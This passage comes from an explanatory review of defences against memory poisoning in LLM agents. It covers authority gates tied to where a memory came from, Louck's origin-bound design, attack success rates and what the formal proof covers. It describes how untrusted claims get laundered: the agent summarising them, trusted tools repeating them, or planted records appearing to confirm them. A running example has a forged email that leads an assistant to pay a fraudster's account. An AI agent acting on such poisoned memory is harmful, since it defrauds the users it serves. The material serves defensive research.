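$$\text{auth}(q) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "no higher than". Outside content has the lowest authority, followed by trusted tools, the user's history, and actions the user has confirmed. The rule applies to each claim separately. If one note contains both the manager's approval limit and an account number from an email, only the account number has the email's low authority.

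The software stores these levels in fields that the language model cannot change. Before the agent acts, a gate compares the level of the relevant claim with the risk of the action. A claim from outside content is enough to let the agent read a document, but a payment needs the user's confirmation. The assistant could therefore remember account 73 and mention it to the manager without being able to pay it.

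In the researchers' tests, the gate stopped every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed confirmed actions. Without the gate, up to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and task. Writing the source into the memory's text was not enough to stop the attacks. In one set of constructed cases, they succeeded 96.7% of the time with such text and 86.7% without it.

The gate depends on correct labels. When 20% of the source labels were missing, it still stopped every attack, but the share of legitimate actions completed fell to 81.4%. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When 10% of actions were wrongly marked as less risky, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

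### Authority that stays with the origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an untrusted claim can come to look trustworthy. The agent can summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant several records that seem to confirm it. In Louck's design, the software records each item's origin based on the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from an untrusted item remains untrusted.

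An untrusted value can lead to a payment only if two independent trusted parties support it or the user approves that exact payment with a single-use authorisation. Changing the account number after approval invalidates the authorisation.

Louck compared this design with other kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. The last column covers legitimate actions based on outside information that no trusted party had confirmed:

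| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Legitimate but unconfirmed action, carried out automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Trust based on content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Tracking derivation | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Controls that assume memory is clean | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Authority bound to origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that two trusted parties had confirmed, which is what Louck means by full utility. But under origin-bound authority, if Halden announces a real change of bank by email and nobody else has confirmed it, the assistant has to ask for approval before paying the new account. That seems reasonable for a payment, but could become tiresome if an agent had to ask about many small actions.

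Louck also tried to improve the content-based defence by having a model score how malicious each memory looked. No threshold separated laundered attacks from legitimate memories. A threshold strict enough to block every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and 25.9% of the attacks got through when every legitimate action was allowed. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) similarly proves a limit on how well a text-only check can tell a laundered record from a legitimate one.

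The comparison does not rule out every rival system. *PerMIT* points out that the controls in the fourth row failed in a configuration that treated all retrieved memory as trusted, so other configurations might do better. Louck also gives SuperLocalMemory as an example of content-based trust, but that system scores the behaviour of the agents that write memories, so the 68% is not a measurement of it.

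#### What the proof covers

Louck used a program to check every state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Attacks were possible against defences based on content or on derivation links that an attacker could change, but the program found none against origin-bound authority in any of the 3,270 reachable states. Further checks and a partly manual argument suggest that the result extends to larger memories, but Louck doesn't claim a complete machine-checked proof of this.

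The proof assumes that the software labels each channel correctly. If a fraudster took over Halden's real mailbox and the firm treated that mailbox as trusted, the false account number would be labeled trusted. Requiring two trusted parties limits the damage from values marked untrusted, but a value that appears only in trusted records skips this check, so the firm has to be careful about which channels it trusts.

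Both gates could also let an attacker cause delays. Suppose the manager has confirmed that Halden's account ends in 20, and an outsider emails the same number. In Louck's procedure, a retrieved untrusted record now supports the payment, so the assistant needs a second trusted party or a new approval. The minimum in Xu and colleagues' rule could have the same effect if the software merged the email with the confirmed record. Neither study tested whether an attacker could overwhelm a manager with approval requests by sending true statements.

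### What a source label leaves unprotected

Origin-bound authority and the gate from Xu and colleagues protect actions by preserving the identity of the source, but neither guarantees a correct answer. In Louck's tests, poisoned memories continued to bias what agents told users because the gate checks only actions with consequences. If the assistant tells the manager that Halden's account ends in 73, the manager might approve the payment, and the software would then record a genuine approval even though the number is false.

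These gates don't protect recall either. An attacker can use links to push the right record out of the search results, and the source labels will still be correct. Fei and colleagues' own-records rule addresses this problem. None of these defences establishes that a record is true. The assistant would need evidence from outside its memory to do that.

Source records can still help after an attack has succeeded. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) concerns memory poisoning that looks like a model failure. A firm that blamed the model for the payment to account 73 might replace the model but leave the false note in memory, where the new model would read it. With a complete source record, the firm could trace the note to the email, then find and correct every other memory derived from that email.
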